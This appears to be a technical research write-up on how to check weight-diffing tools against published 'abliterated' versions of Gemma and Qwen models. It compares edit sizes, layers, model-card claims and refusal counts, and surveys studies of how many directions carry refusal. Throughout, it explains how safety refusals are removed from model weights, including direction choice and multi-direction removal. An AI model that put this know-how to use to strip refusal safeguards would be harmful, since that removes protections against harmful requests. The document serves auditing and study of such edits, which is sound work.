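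The averages also hide differences between matrices in the same model. A matrix with a top-direction share above 90% has an effective rank of 1 by definition, so jwest33's average effective rank of 5.4 means that a good many of its matrices fall below 90%, even though the average share is 94.4%. The toolkit's effective ranks appear to stop at 20. If so, at least 23% of jwest33's changed tensors must have an effective rank above 1, since (5.4 − 1)/(20 − 1) is 0.23. The same calculation gives at least 41% for coder3101 and 50% for apostate. Models with a high average effective rank could therefore still contain many exact rank-one edits, so a diffing tool should be scored matrix by matrix.

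### Checking the extent of an edit

Huihui's 12 changed tensors are the attention output projection and the MLP down projection in each of layers 18 to 23. trevorjs's model card, *gemma 4 12B it uncensored*, gives layers 15 to 47 as the edited range. Two matrices in each of those 33 layers make 66, which matches the number of changed tensors that Abliterlitics found.

The best-documented case is abliterix. Its card, *gemma 4 12B it abliterix*, lists separate strength profiles for the attention and MLP matrices, each with a peak layer and a distance beyond which there is no edit. With these settings, the program should have changed 27 attention output projections and 31 MLP down projections, a total of 58 matrices in 31 layers. Abliterlitics measured the same number of changed matrices and layers.

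If prithiv changed at most two matrices per layer, the counts alone (56 changes in 33 layers) imply that 23 layers have two edited matrices and ten have one. Separate profiles for attention and MLP matrices would produce this pattern. The automated tool Heretic uses such profiles, and Abliterlitics identifies the upload as an independent run of Heretic.

The model card for OBLITERATUS's *Gemma 4 12B OBLITERATED* conflicts with the weights. It describes a first pass over layers 12 to 21 and a second over layers 22 to 46, 35 in total, but Abliterlitics found changes in only 21 layers. The second pass may have left some layers unchanged, or the card may describe a different release from the one tested. A tester who used the card as ground truth would mark a diffing tool wrong for correctly reporting the other 14 layers as unchanged.

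### Checking the size

At this width, the answer key predicts a relative edit of about 0.016 for a full-strength edit and an even spread across directions. Three of the clean edits are fairly close, with trevorjs at 0.017, prithiv at 0.020 and huihui at 0.022. The other two, abliterix at 0.011 and llmfan46 at 0.035, are further away.

Huihui's figure is 1.37 times the prediction. Either its matrices write more strongly along r than along a typical direction, or λ was above 1, or both. The size alone doesn't show which explanation is right, but recovering λ from the weights would.

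The published settings for abliterix give an average strength λ of about 0.65 over the 58 matrices, which predicts a relative edit of 0.0104. The measured value is 0.0114, about 9% higher. So a partial-strength edit should produce the low figure that looked like a failed prediction, and the matrices write only slightly more along the removed directions than along typical ones.

This agreement is weak evidence about which direction was removed, because removing a random direction from the same matrices at the same strength would also give a relative edit of about 0.0104.

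Llmfan46's edit is more than twice the predicted size, and its method is a reason to doubt that it is an ordinary projection. Abliterlitics lists the method as ARA, which Bahushruth (2026), in *gemma-4-E4B-it-abliterated*, expands as "Arbitrary Rank Ablation". Such a method need not produce a rank-one edit, or tie the row vector to the original matrix as the projection formula does. This edit is nevertheless close to rank one. To find out whether it is also close to a projection, a tester would have to compare the row vector from SVD with Wᵀu₁.

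### Percentages that can't be right

Three of the average top-direction shares exceed 100%, which is impossible for a fraction of a total. Abliterlitics attributes this to numerical noise and recommends reading such values as 100%. They still show that the measurement can be off by at least half a percentage point.

Exact rank-one edits should fall slightly below 100% because uploaders save the edited weights in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. If a matrix's entries follow a bell curve, rounding them to BF16 after an edit adds a random difference, calculated at about 0.17% of the matrix's size. This difference has no preferred direction, so nearly all of it falls outside the largest rank-one part.

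Rounding matters more for smaller edits. It would account for about 2% of the squared size of a difference as small as abliterix's and about 0.6% for one as large as huihui's. Abliterix's share of 98.7% is therefore about what a perfect rank-one edit would give after saving. Llmfan46's share is 96.6%, although its edit is so large that rounding should account for only 0.2%. About 3% of that difference seems to be real structure outside the main direction, even though the effective rank is 1.0 and the label is "clean".

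Abliterlitics gives a second measure, called "lowrank-cap", which it defines as the fraction of the difference that a rank-one reconstruction can capture. By that definition it should equal the top-direction share, and for most of the ten variants the two are within five percentage points. They disagree badly for two:

| Variant | Top-direction share ("energy-top1") | "Lowrank-cap" |
|---|---|---|
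| obliteratus | 18.9% | 94.5% |
| openyourmind | 60.1% | 27.6% |

In its table for the trained adapters, Abliterlitics instead describes lowrank-cap as "rank-2 energy", but that doesn't explain the obliteratus figure either. The second part can't be larger than the first, so the two together could capture at most 37.8% of the energy. Reaching 94.5% would take at least five parts. The column must use a higher rank than the one in either definition, at least for this variant.

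Openyourmind has the opposite problem. The largest part's average share, 60.1%, is above the lowrank-cap figure, but a reconstruction with one or more parts must capture at least as much as the largest part alone. The likely cause is averaging. Openyourmind changed normalisation gains as well as matrices, and each changed vector contributes a share of 100% because a vector always has rank one. If the 329 tensors changed in jwest33 are all the model's projection matrices, and openyourmind changed the same ones, then the other 285 of the 614 tensors with full SVD results for openyourmind are mostly vectors. Excluding them would lower the average share to about 26%, below the lowrank-cap figure as it should be, and raise the average effective rank from 10.6 to about 19.

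That reconstruction depends on an assumption about which tensors changed, but it fits both numbers. If it is right, openyourmind's edit is far more diffuse than it appears in the table. The shares for the five clean variants don't have this problem if the editors changed only matrices, as with huihui and abliterix.

### Are the ten edits really unrelated?

Abliterlitics also measured how similar the edits are by computing the cosine between each pair of variants' weight differences, using the tensors that both editors had changed. All the cosines were near zero, and it concluded that the edits are "geometrically independent". It gives a number only for prithiv, whose cosine with every other variant is 0.06 or less.

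This is surprising because the edits should resemble one another if refusal depends on one direction. All ten editors started from the same model and wanted to reduce refusals, and every edited model refused fewer of 400 harmful requests than the original.

Part of the answer is that a cosine between edits is much smaller than the cosine between the directions behind them. Take two ordinary abliterations of the same matrix, with directions a and b. Their weight differences are −λₐ a(aᵀW) and −λ_b b(bᵀW). Multiplying these entry by entry, adding up and dividing by their sizes gives

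cosine between edits = (a·b) × cosine between Wᵀa and Wᵀb,

as long as both strengths are positive. The first factor compares the column vectors and the second the row vectors. If W writes equally in all directions, the second factor is also a·b, and the cosine between the edits is simply the square of the cosine between the directions.

| Cosine between directions | Cosine between edits, for an even spread |
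|---|---|
| 0.91 | 0.83 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.24 | 0.06 |
| 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.016 (typical of chance) | 0.0003 |

So prithiv's maximum edit cosine of 0.06 corresponds to a cosine of about 0.24 between directions, which is 15 standard deviations above chance at this width. Even an edit cosine of 0.01, which would look like zero on a colour chart, would indicate directions far more closely related than random ones. A small edit cosine is therefore not enough to call two edits independent.

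0.24 is an estimate, because real matrices don't write equally strongly in every direction. If W writes very strongly along some direction that a and b both contain a little of, the two row vectors will be nearly parallel, and an edit cosine of 0.06 would mean a direction cosine of only about 0.06. If W instead makes the row vectors nearly perpendicular, the directions' cosine could be above 0.24. We can be sure only that the directions' cosine is at least as large as the edits' cosine, because the second factor can't exceed 1. The formula covers only rank-one projections, so it doesn't apply to obliteratus, for example.

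A cosine of 0.24 is still low for two measurements of the same thing. *Autoresearch* (Suiche, 2026) studied a different model, Qwen3.8-27B, and recovered an unpublished direction from a checkpoint's weight difference, which had a top-direction share of 0.988. It also reported a cosine of 0.91 between directions obtained from two different prompt sets. If the Gemma editors had differed only in their prompts, and Gemma behaves similarly, their edits should have cosines of around 0.8.

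Flipping the sign of a direction can't produce a false zero, because both factors in the formula change sign and their product stays the same. Restoring row lengths, as trevorjs and abliterix did, would tilt the column vectors too little to bring a high cosine near zero, unless the row lengths varied enormously.

A lack of overlap could be a more serious problem, because two editors who changed no tensors in common have no edit cosine. A chart that showed the missing value as zero would make their edits look perpendicular. This can't explain the result for trevorjs and abliterix, because their documented layers and matrix types imply that all 58 matrices abliterix changed are among the 66 that trevorjs changed.

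In its other comparison, Abliterlitics returned a cosine of 1.00000 for two uploads of Gemma 4 E4B with identical weights. This is only a partial control, because it shows that the toolkit can recognise identical edits but not that it handles intermediate cases correctly. A better control would use two edits made with directions whose cosine is known to be 0.5, for which the toolkit should return about 0.25. The toolkit is open source, so others can run this check. They can also extract u₁ from each published edit and compare the directions directly, which avoids the squaring.

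On this evidence, the directions probably differ. The editors could have arrived at different vectors in many ways. They may have measured at different source layers, and the abliterix card specifies a separate direction for each layer. Trevorjs used the biprojected method, which removes the harmless component, but that step alone would reduce a cosine of 1 to 0.24 only if the raw vector had a cosine of 0.97 with the harmless mean. A few very large activation values could produce a cosine that high if an editor didn't clip them.

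Different directions can also share a component. Suppose that every editor's direction combines the same refusal vector s with something unrelated. If each direction had a cosine of about 0.49 with s, their cosines with one another would be 0.24, because 0.49² is 0.24. The edits would then look almost unrelated, even though they all reduced how much the model writes along s. It is unknown whether this is true of Gemma 4 12B, but the near-zero cosines don't exclude it.

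One abliteration's direction can't serve as the answer key when testing a diffing tool on another. A tool that recovered prithiv's direction perfectly would score about 0.24 or less against a direction recovered from another clean variant. A refusal direction newly measured on the original model could match just as poorly, even if it met the usual definition.

### Twenty-three uploads of Gemma 4 E4B

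Collecting uploads of the smaller model by label can produce a mixed set. Abliterlitics' *Gemma 4 E4B* separates 23 uploads into 16 plain abliterations, three fine-tuned ones and four other models. It also groups the uploads by the types of tensor they change.

| Tensors that differ from the original | Uploads | Number changed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention output projections | 3 | 21 to 29 |
| Attention output and MLP down projections | 10 | 34 to 84 |
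| The same two types plus query and key projections | 1 | 89 |
| MLP matrices and per-layer gates | 1 | 152 |
| All seven projection types in every layer | 4 | 294 |
| Twelve types of tensor | 4 | 345 to 381 |

Only the first two groups, 13 uploads in total, limit their changes to matrices that write to the residual stream, as the original formula requires. Query and key projections take the residual stream as input. The upload with 152 changes leaves attention untouched, but two of the three types of MLP matrix it changes also take the residual stream as input. Projecting r out of such a matrix's input puts r on the right-hand side of ΔW, so a tool that looks for r only among the column vectors would miss it.

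One of the 13, treadon-disin, is a false positive. Abliterlitics says it uses the same method as an abliteration but targets the model's habit of hedging and staying neutral. It changes 40 matrices, all attention output or MLP down projections, so the location of its edits doesn't distinguish it from its neighbours in the table. But the edited model refused 266 of 400 harmful requests, against 277 for the original. The projection formula probably holds for this model, but the direction isn't refusal.

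The number of abliterations could be 13 rather than 16, depending on what the word means. Abliterlitics names four uploads as its non-abliterated baselines, but elsewhere on the page it describes every model in the last two groups of the table as "not abliterations at all", which would also exclude obliteratus, bendernina and physshell. These three models are labelled as abliterations and refuse less than the original, but their changes spread over 12 types of tensor and don't resemble the documented edit.

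### A large change with no effect on the refusal count

The upload that Abliterlitics calls sdft differs from the original in 381 of 719 tensors, or 53%. Its uploader says it descends from an uncensored model. It refused 277 of the 400 harmful requests, the same number as the original.

The two models didn't give the same answers, though. The results by category imply that sdft complied with two more cybercrime requests than the original, one fewer about other illegal activity and one fewer involving copyright, which leaves the totals equal. Differences this small could easily be noise, but equal totals don't prove that the models behave identically.

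Obliteratus changes the same 381 tensors as sdft, and its changes are on average 7.5 times as large. Its refusals fell to 112, and it lost a good deal of general ability. So the list of changed tensors doesn't show whether a model kept the original's refusals or lost most of them. Sdft's small changes may be what remained after rounding erased most of a trained update, as happened to two merged adapters in the 12B comparison.

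Counting changed tensors is also misleading because most of the changed tensors in obliteratus, bendernina and physshell barely changed. The median size of a change is near zero, while the average is around 1.2 and one tensor in 20 has a change of about 5 or more, so a few tensors account for nearly all of the edit. A tool that ranks tensors by the size of the change would find the important ones immediately. A tester told only that half the model is different would look in the wrong places.

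### Copies, and lists that only look like copies

Only two of the four clusters that Abliterlitics reports as having "identical weights" contain identical or nearly identical models. Infinimind and trevorjs are bit-for-bit identical. Bendernina and physshell have a cosine of 0.99999 across 345 tensors, so they are the same model for practical purposes. In the other two clusters, the same tensors were changed, but the resulting weights differ.

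The match between sdft and obliteratus is of that weaker kind, and so is the match among four fine-tuned uploads. Each of the four has the same 294 changed tensors, which are the seven projection matrices in each of the model's 42 layers. Training every projection matrix produces this list, whatever the training data. Two of the four uploads are fine-tuned abliterations and the other two were never abliterated, so the list can't be used to tell them apart.

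Model cards don't reliably show which uploads are copies. The card for infinimind's upload, *gemma 4 E4B it uncensored*, names Heretic as the program and credits TrevorJS for "experiment methodology". A reader would assume someone had used TrevorJS's method to produce new weights. Bendernina and physshell don't credit each other.

The bit-for-bit copy is useful as a control because it gives a rough idea of how much test results can differ when the weights are identical. In the same tests, one copy refused three of 400 harmful requests and the other refused six, and their scores on a set of school mathematics problems differed by almost half a percentage point. Abliterlitics interprets the refusal figures as "different safety at the refusal threshold", but the weights are identical, so the difference must come from something else, such as the accompanying configuration files, small numerical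 differences between runs or the language model that judged the answers.

A diffing tool should find no differences in this pair. If a tool that works from outputs reports that one copy is more cautious, the tester knows the finding is false. Pairs with a known difference can't provide this test, because a plausible but invented finding may go unnoticed among the real ones.

### Differences in the files

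Some uploads differ from the original in ways that have no effect on the model. Seven of the Gemma 4 E4B uploads contain 665 tensors instead of 719. The model shares key and value projections in 18 of its 42 layers, and these uploads lack the corresponding tensors. Abliterlitics copied the missing tensors from the original without loss. A tool that counted each missing tensor as a change would report 88 changes for the upload called heresy, although the editor made only 34.

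The 12B uploads also differ from the original in how they store the weights. The apostate upload is about 2 GB larger because it stores two identical copies of the embedding matrix, one for input and one for output. Prithiv's weights come in five files instead of one, and another upload uses older names for some of its tensors. Comparing file sizes or checksums would flag all of these differences. A tester has to match tensors by their role in the model before subtracting them.

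### What a label is worth

Knowing the name of the program or uploader isn't enough to identify the edit either. Six labels appear in both comparisons, but the number of changed tensors under the same label differs greatly between the two.

| Label | Changed in Gemma 4 E4B | Changed in Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|
| coder3101 | 21 | 86 |
| huihui | 70 | 12 |
| trevorjs | 84 | 66 |
| abliterix | 89 | 58 |
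| apostate | 152 | 60 |
| obliteratus | 381 | 144 |

The larger model has more layers, but for four of the six labels, the edit made fewer than three-quarters as many changes to it as to the smaller model. The kind of edit can also differ between models. Abliterix altered query and key projections only in the smaller one. Some of this variation comes from automated searches that produce different settings for each model, and some from software updates. Abliterlitics notes that the apostate edit of the 12B model was made with an old version of the apostate program. To predict an edit, a tester therefore needs at least the program's version and settings as well as its name.

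An edited model can also appear under the original's name. One Hugging Face page is titled "Gemma 4 12B" but carries the card of OBLITERATUS's edited model. Anyone who downloaded it as the original for a comparison would be subtracting one abliterated model's weights from another's.

False labels can make a bad tool score higher than a good one. Suppose a tester labels all 23 uploads of Gemma 4 E4B as abliterated, though four are not, and scores tools against those labels. A tool that classifies every upload as abliterated would score 100%, while a tool that classifies every upload correctly would score 83%.

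The 16 abliterations include two pairs of copies, so they amount to 14 distinct edits, or 12 without the broad edits. If a tool succeeded on 16 independent cases, a tester could rule out a failure rate above 17% with 95% confidence. With 12 cases, the limit rises to 22%.

Even that calculation wrongly treats the distinct edits as independent. All of them start from the same original model, and many come from Heretic or programs derived from it. A tool could pass every case because it handles this model's layout well, or because it suits the kind of edit Heretic makes. A few well-documented edits of other models, made with other programs, would be a better test of whether the tool works more generally than ten more uploads of Gemma 4 E4B.

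## Two edits of Qwen3.5-27B and the unreported choice of layer

Subtracting an original model from its abliterated copy shows which matrices the editor changed and by how much, but not the layer at which the editor measured the refusal direction. Two abliterations of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, which has 64 layers, differ mainly in that choice. huihui-ai published one on February 27, 2026. The other comes from a June 2026 LessWrong post and was made to find out whether choosing the direction more carefully would reduce the edit's drop in score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods.

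Both editors computed a difference-in-means vector and projected it out of the weights. According to the post, huihui-ai took the vector from layer 38, at the last token of the prompt. The layer is set by a fixed rule of 60% of the model's depth, which gives 38.4 for 64 layers. The procedure computes only this one vector and does not test its effects.

The post's author instead ran the search designed by Arditi and colleagues, which selected the vector at layer 29 and the fifth token from the end. Removing that vector barely changed the model's predictions on harmless prompts. The KL divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, was 0.034, where zero means no change.

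The author had to adapt the search code because Qwen3.5-27B mixes two kinds of attention, each with its own output projection. The model has 48 layers with linear attention and 16 with standard attention, according to DreamFast's comparison of three abliterations of it, which the hosting company FriendliAI reposts. The 64 attention output projections and 64 MLP down projections make 128 writing matrices besides the embedding.

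### How certain is layer 38?

The number 38 comes from a 60% rule in a public script. huihui-ai's model card links to the script but doesn't list the layer used for the edit. The post's author assumed that huihui-ai had followed the script's rule.

The weights are consistent with this account but don't confirm which layer the vector came from, because a vector from layer 20 or layer 50 could have changed them by the same amount. DreamFast found that huihui-ai had changed all 128 matrices, by 1.56% of their size on average. At this model's width of 5,120, the answer key predicts 1.40% for a full-strength edit to a matrix whose size is spread evenly across directions. The measured change therefore fits a plain projection at about full strength in every layer.

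Layer 38 is probably right, but it is a hypothesis for a tester to check, whereas the editor who used layer 29 reported it. *Refusal direction abliteration in Falcon3 1B Instruct*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the linked script as a reference implementation and the technique as removing the direction from activations while the model runs. If the script does only that, huihui-ai must have used other code to write the edit into the matrices, and that code could have used a different layer. huihui-ai also does not edit every model the same way, since its edit of Gemma 4 12B changed only six layers. The script may also have changed between February and June.

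### Three settings that share one word

"The layer" of an abliteration can mean the layer where the editor measured the direction, a layer whose matrices the editor changed, or the layer where the change is strongest. In *Projected Abliteration*, Lai separately names the two source layers used for measurement and the 31 layers edited in Gemma 3 12B.

A tester can read the edited layers from the list of matrices that changed. huihui-ai's edit changed matrices in all 64 layers. This method is exact as long as the tester excludes changes caused by saving or converting the files. In an edit of Qwen3.5-27B made with Heretic, DreamFast found 48 normalisation vectors that differed from the original only because of rounding. The same 48 differences appeared in another editor's upload, so they are very unlikely to be deliberate. The Heretic edit covers 50 layers, from 14 to 63. Counting the rounded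 vectors as edits would add 11 of the earlier layers, for a total of 61.

A tester can compute the strength at each layer from the weight difference, using the formula for λ in the answer key. Rounding to BF16 should matter little, because it changes what a typical matrix writes along r by only about 0.17%. By this derivation, the tester should recover λ to within about 0.2%, which is enough to easily distinguish a strength of 0.95 from 1.

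The edit does not directly show which layer r came from. The formula for ΔW includes r but not its source layer, so if two layers gave the same vector, the resulting edits would be identical. The size of the change does not identify the source layer either, because the matrices that write most along r can be far from the layer where the editor measured it. In huihui-ai's edit, DreamFast measured the largest changes in layers 3, 0 and 26.

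The model's answers don't reveal the source layer either. *Refusal is redundantly distributed not localized*, a LessWrong post from July 2026, compared three interventions on Llama 3.1 8B at inference time. One removed layer 12's direction at every layer, another removed each layer's own direction, and the third did the same but skipped layer 12. On 100 harmful prompts, a keyword test gave success rates of 97%, 97% and 98%. Those rates alone don't show whether an edit used one direction or 32. If the edits were stored in the weights, comparing the edited weights with the originals would show which, because the recovered column vectors would match across layers if the edit used one direction and differ if it used 32.

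### Inferring the source layer

To infer the source layer, a tester has to measure a candidate direction at every layer and token position of the original model and compare each with the vector recovered from ΔW. With 64 layers and five positions, there are 320 candidates. A random vector would typically have a cosine of about 0.014 with the recovered one, so a match well above chance is easy to find. But many candidates will match well, which makes it hard to tell which layer was the source.

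Neighbouring layers give similar directions because each layer adds its output to the residual stream. The difference-in-means vector after a layer is therefore the vector before it plus the difference in that layer's mean output. If each layer added a perpendicular part 20% as long as the existing vector, adjacent directions would have a cosine of 1/√1.04, or 0.98, and directions nine layers apart would still have a cosine of 0.84. Real layers won't be so uniform, but Lai's *Norm-Preserving Biprojected Abliteration* relies on the same kind of similarity. It compares directions from consecutive layers by cosine and treats stable agreement as a reason to reuse one direction nearby.

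Not knowing the original prompts makes the match even less certain. In Suiche's work on Qwen3.8-27B, directions from two prompt sets had a cosine of 0.91. If the same figure held here, and the effects of prompts and layers were independent, the correct layer would score 0.91 and its neighbour 0.89. A gap of 0.02 could easily reverse with another sample of prompts. The tester can measure this uncertainty by drawing new samples many times and recording which layer scores highest each time. If the highest-scoring layer varies between 36 and 40, the test can only narrow the choice to that range.

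The two Qwen edits also used different token positions. This matters because attention carries information about the request from earlier tokens to the last one, so a refusal component may appear at an earlier position first and at the last token some layers later. If so, layer 29 at one position could resemble layer 33 at another, and a tester who tried only the last token would report the wrong layer with a good score.

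Layer numbering can also differ. Arditi and colleagues define a layer's activation as the stream at the start of that layer. According to the documentation for *llm abliteration*, an abliteration program, the script huihui-ai links to reads the equivalent of the stream at the end of a layer, and the end of layer 38 is the start of layer 39. But the script's list of activations normally begins with the embedding, so item 38 may instead be the start of layer 38. The source layers of the two Qwen edits are therefore either nine or ten layers apart.

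A tester can't safely shorten the search by assuming editors prefer certain kinds of layer. Lai chose both source layers in Gemma 3 12B because they use global attention, which can draw on all the preceding text. The closest equivalent in Qwen3.5-27B would be the 16 standard-attention layers, but neither layer 29 nor layer 38 is among them.

Comparing huihui-ai's edit with one whose source layer is known could help identify huihui-ai's layer on the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, but not on the 27B model. On the 9B model, DreamFast found a median cosine of 1.0 between huihui-ai's edit and one made with Heretic. If both are rank-one projections, they must have used almost exactly the same vector, so if the Heretic user recorded a source layer, it would be a strong candidate for huihui-ai's as well. On the 27B model, the median was 0.156. Assuming an even spread, that corresponds to a cosine of about 0.4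 between directions, which is far above chance but much too low to identify a common source.

### A better-documented edit of Gemma 3 27B

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied whether language models can detect a concept added to their residual stream. They suspected that refusal training teaches models to deny having internal states, so they also tested an abliterated Gemma 3 27B. An appendix describes how they made it.

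They computed a separate difference-in-means direction for each of the model's 62 layers and removed it from that layer's activations while the model ran. They divided the layers into 14 consecutive regions and chose a removal strength for each through an automated search of 500 trials. A language model scored the answers in each trial for harmfulness and coherence.

In this record, each layer supplies its own direction, so the source layer is known, which is the hardest thing to determine for huihui-ai's edit. The record also allows a much less ambiguous test than matching a single vector. If someone stored the edit in the weights using the same directions, a tester could compare the vector recovered from each layer with the candidates from all 62 layers and arrange the cosines in a grid, with recovered vectors as rows and candidates as columns. The best matches should run along the diagonal.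 If the editor had used one source layer throughout, they would all fall in the same column. A difference in layer numbering would shift the whole diagonal by one. Any single row might be off by a layer or two, but 62 rows together should show the pattern clearly.

A tester could check the strengths in a similar way. If the editor applied the regional settings directly as λ, a plot of λ against depth should form at most 14 flat steps. The appendix doesn't give the 14 values or the boundaries between regions, so the tester could confirm only the stepped shape.

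All of this depends on whether the released model contains edited weights, which the published accounts don't make clear. The appendix links to a checkpoint on Hugging Face immediately after describing an edit made during inference. In the accompanying LessWrong post, *Mechanisms of introspective awareness*, Macar and Yang list base, instruct and abliterated "checkpoints", which suggests a saved model, but they don't explain how they stored the edit. Edited weights seem more likely than not, since an unchanged copy would be of little use without special code to apply the edit. Subtracting the original model's weights from the checkpoint's would show whether they differ. If they don't, the checkpoint can't be used to test tools that compare weights.

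If the weights do differ, they generally can't be an exact copy of the edit in the appendix. The proof that a running intervention and a weight edit are equivalent requires the same direction at every layer. When the directions differ, removing layer 20's direction from the stream also removes whatever earlier layers wrote along it, but editing layer 10's matrices with layer 10's direction can leave some of what that layer writes along layer 20's direction. If the two directions have a cosine of 0.9, an output of layer 10 that originally lay entirely along layer 20's direction keeps 1 − 0.9², or 19%, of its component along it.

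The strengths don't carry over either, because removals from the stream compound from layer to layer. If the direction stays the same, removing 5% of a component at each of 40 layers leaves 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%, of the original component. Editing the writing matrices with a λ of 0.05 instead leaves 95% of everything they write along r. A tester who expected λ to match the paper's strengths could mark a correct tool as wrong. The editors would also need to document how they converted the running intervention to the saved weights.

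### What a full answer key requires

Each of these edits was published with some of the details needed to check a diffing tool's output. The table lists the details given in the model card, the LessWrong post and the paper, but not what a tester could infer from linked code or from the weights.

| Item | huihui-ai, Qwen3.5-27B | LessWrong author, Qwen3.5-27B | Macar and colleagues, Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
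| Original model | Name only | Name only | Name only |
| Direction file | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Source layer and token position | Absent | Layer 29, fifth token from the end | Each layer its own source, position absent |
| Edited matrices | Absent | All that write to the residual stream | Absent, since the edit acts on activations |
| Strengths | Absent | Full, implied by the method | 14 regional strengths, values absent |
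| Numerical precision | Absent | Absent | Absent |

The record should give the exact revision of the original model, because developers can replace files without changing the name.

The direction file should contain the vector that the editor removed, after any cleaning, or one vector per layer if they differ. The editor should also record the source layer, the token position, the layer numbering convention, and whether the measurement was taken at the start or end of the layer. Listing the edited matrices by name lets a tester separate deliberate changes from rounding. The LessWrong author's phrase "every weight that writes to the residual stream", for instance, leaves some doubt about whether the edit included the embedding. The editor should give one strength per matrix and specify whether it applies to weights or activations.

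Numerical precision matters both when measuring the direction and when saving the edited weights. Like Lai, the uploader of *gemma-2-27b-it-abliterated* measured the direction on a compressed copy of the model and then edited the original files, so measuring it again at full precision might not give exactly the same direction.

The direction file would be the most useful single item for an uploader to add to a model card. With it, a tester who doesn't know the prompts or the source layer can still score a tool that recovers the direction from weights. The tester would still need the source layer to score a tool's prediction of where the editor measured the direction.

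## When refusal occupies more than one direction

When an edit removes one direction from each matrix, the tester has a single vector to recover. Some editors remove several directions at once, because researchers have found models in which more than one direction controls refusal. A weight comparison should then return the subspace those directions span, and the tester needs a different way to score it.

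### Concept cones

Arditi and colleagues obtained refusal directions by averaging activations. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues searched for them by gradient descent, adjusting a vector in small steps to reduce a penalty. The penalty rose if the model still refused harmful prompts with the vector removed, still answered harmless prompts with the vector added, or answered harmless prompts differently with the vector removed.

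They then used the same penalty to look for whole regions of working directions. Given perpendicular unit vectors b₁ to b_N, the cone they define contains every combination

a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a_N b_N, with every a at least zero,

apart from the zero vector. In two dimensions this is a quarter of the plane. It is a concept cone for refusal if every direction inside it works as a refusal direction. Wollschläger and colleagues exclude negative coefficients because they could introduce opposing effects.

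The search for a cone began with random basis vectors. At each step, the program sampled directions from inside the cone, computed the penalty for the samples and for the basis vectors, adjusted the basis to reduce the penalty, and made the basis vectors perpendicular again. The program scored the basis vectors separately because they lie on the cone's edges, where directions tend to fail first.

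To test a finished cone, the researchers drew 256 directions from it, removed each in turn from the running model and measured how often the model complied with harmful prompts. They found working cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. But the weakest directions in a cone worked less well as its dimension grew, particularly in small models, and in Gemma 2 2B performance fell sharply beyond four dimensions.

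A model with a five-dimensional refusal cone may have fewer than five refusal mechanisms. Two perpendicular directions may act through the same mechanism, since later layers can turn a change along one into a change along the other. For example, Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction in Gemma 2 2B that was perpendicular to the difference-in-means vector, and removing either one weakened the other in later layers.

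They therefore set a stricter condition, representational independence, under which removing one direction leaves the other's cosine with the activations unchanged at every layer. After adding this condition to the penalty, they found several refusal directions that came close to meeting it. Each worked better than a random vector, although later ones worked less well than earlier ones. When they removed these directions together from Gemma 2 2B, refusal fell further with each direction added, and removing four or more reduced it further than removing the difference-in-means vector did. Combining difference-in-means vectors from several layers did not produce a similar gain.

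This is good evidence for more than one mechanism, at least in that model. The method has a weakness, though, because the search rewarded answers that matched fixed targets, which the researchers had generated by removing or adding the difference-in-means vector. They acknowledge that using the same targets throughout may have kept the search from finding fully distinct mechanisms, and that other regions of refusal directions may exist.

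### Several directions from one layer

Piras, Mura and colleagues (2025), in *SOM Directions are Better than One*, stayed closer to the original averaging method. They used a self-organising map, which is a grid of prototype vectors fitted to data so that neighbours on the grid resemble each other. They fitted a grid of 16 prototypes to a model's activations on harmful prompts at one chosen layer, then subtracted the mean activation on harmless prompts from each prototype to get 16 candidate directions. With only one prototype, the procedure is approximately difference-in-means.

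An automated search then picked between two and seven of the candidates, and the researchers removed the chosen set at every layer as the model ran. Llama 2 7B complied with 7.5% of harmful test prompts when they removed two directions and 59% when they removed seven. Their single-direction baseline achieved 0%, but they note that they could not reproduce the 22.6% that Arditi and colleagues had reported for this model.

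A set of directions can outperform a single baseline vector simply because that vector was a poor choice. Piras and colleagues also tested single directions found by Wollschläger's gradient method, so their results can separate the effect of a better vector from the effect of using several. In Gemma 2 9B, compliance was 39% with the difference-in-means vector, 92% with the best gradient-found vector and 96% with several map directions, so most of the improvement came from a better single vector. In Llama 3 8B, the figures were 15%, 32% and 88%, so a better vector helped much less than using several.

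Informal tests on seven small chat models suggest similar variation. Removing one direction from Qwen-1.8B-Chat produced compliance of about 91%, and the directions measured at its middle and later layers were closely aligned. In Llama 3.2 1B, removing the best single direction produced only 21% compliance, and directions from distant layers were only weakly aligned. Removing a four-dimensional space raised compliance to 36%. Refusal in the Llama model clearly isn't confined to the one direction tested, and it doesn't seem to be confined to those four dimensions either.

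The number of directions may depend on how developers train a model to refuse. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) links easily removed refusals in OLMo 2 1B to training examples with repetitive openings. More varied openings could raise the stable rank of the activation changes and make refusal harder to remove with a vector. Stable rank is the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. It is the reciprocal of the top-direction share, so a stable rank of 4 corresponds to a share of 25%.

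In reasoning models, part of the refusal signal can also lie outside the residual stream, in the text that the model writes before its answer. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) tested this on 100 harmful instructions that the models had refused. The experimenters steered a model towards compliance, then switched the steering off and gave the model the chain of thought it had written while steered. From this and related tests, the paper concludes that the residual stream and the written reasoning carry refusal jointly. Removing more directions from the stream wouldn't directly erase a refusal that the model had already written into its reasoning.

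### Why one direction often suffices

None of this shows that an editor needs several directions. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) examines how many are needed both to cause refusal by adding them and to suppress it by removing them. It compares spaces of one, two, three and five dimensions in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.1 8B. For refusals that come from safety training, one dimension was enough and further dimensions added little.

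They also found that quite different single directions controlled refusal about equally well. In Qwen, these included directions from principal component analysis, even though that method subtracts the average harmful-harmless difference (the difference-in-means vector) before it looks for directions. The same method failed in Llama.

The result doesn't extend to every kind of refusal. When Wang and colleagues instructed the models to refuse everything, even a five-dimensional space built for this type of refusal failed to control it reliably. The space built for safety refusals had little effect on these instructed refusals. The exact boundary between the two types is uncertain because the tests covered only two models, with 50 prompts in each setting.

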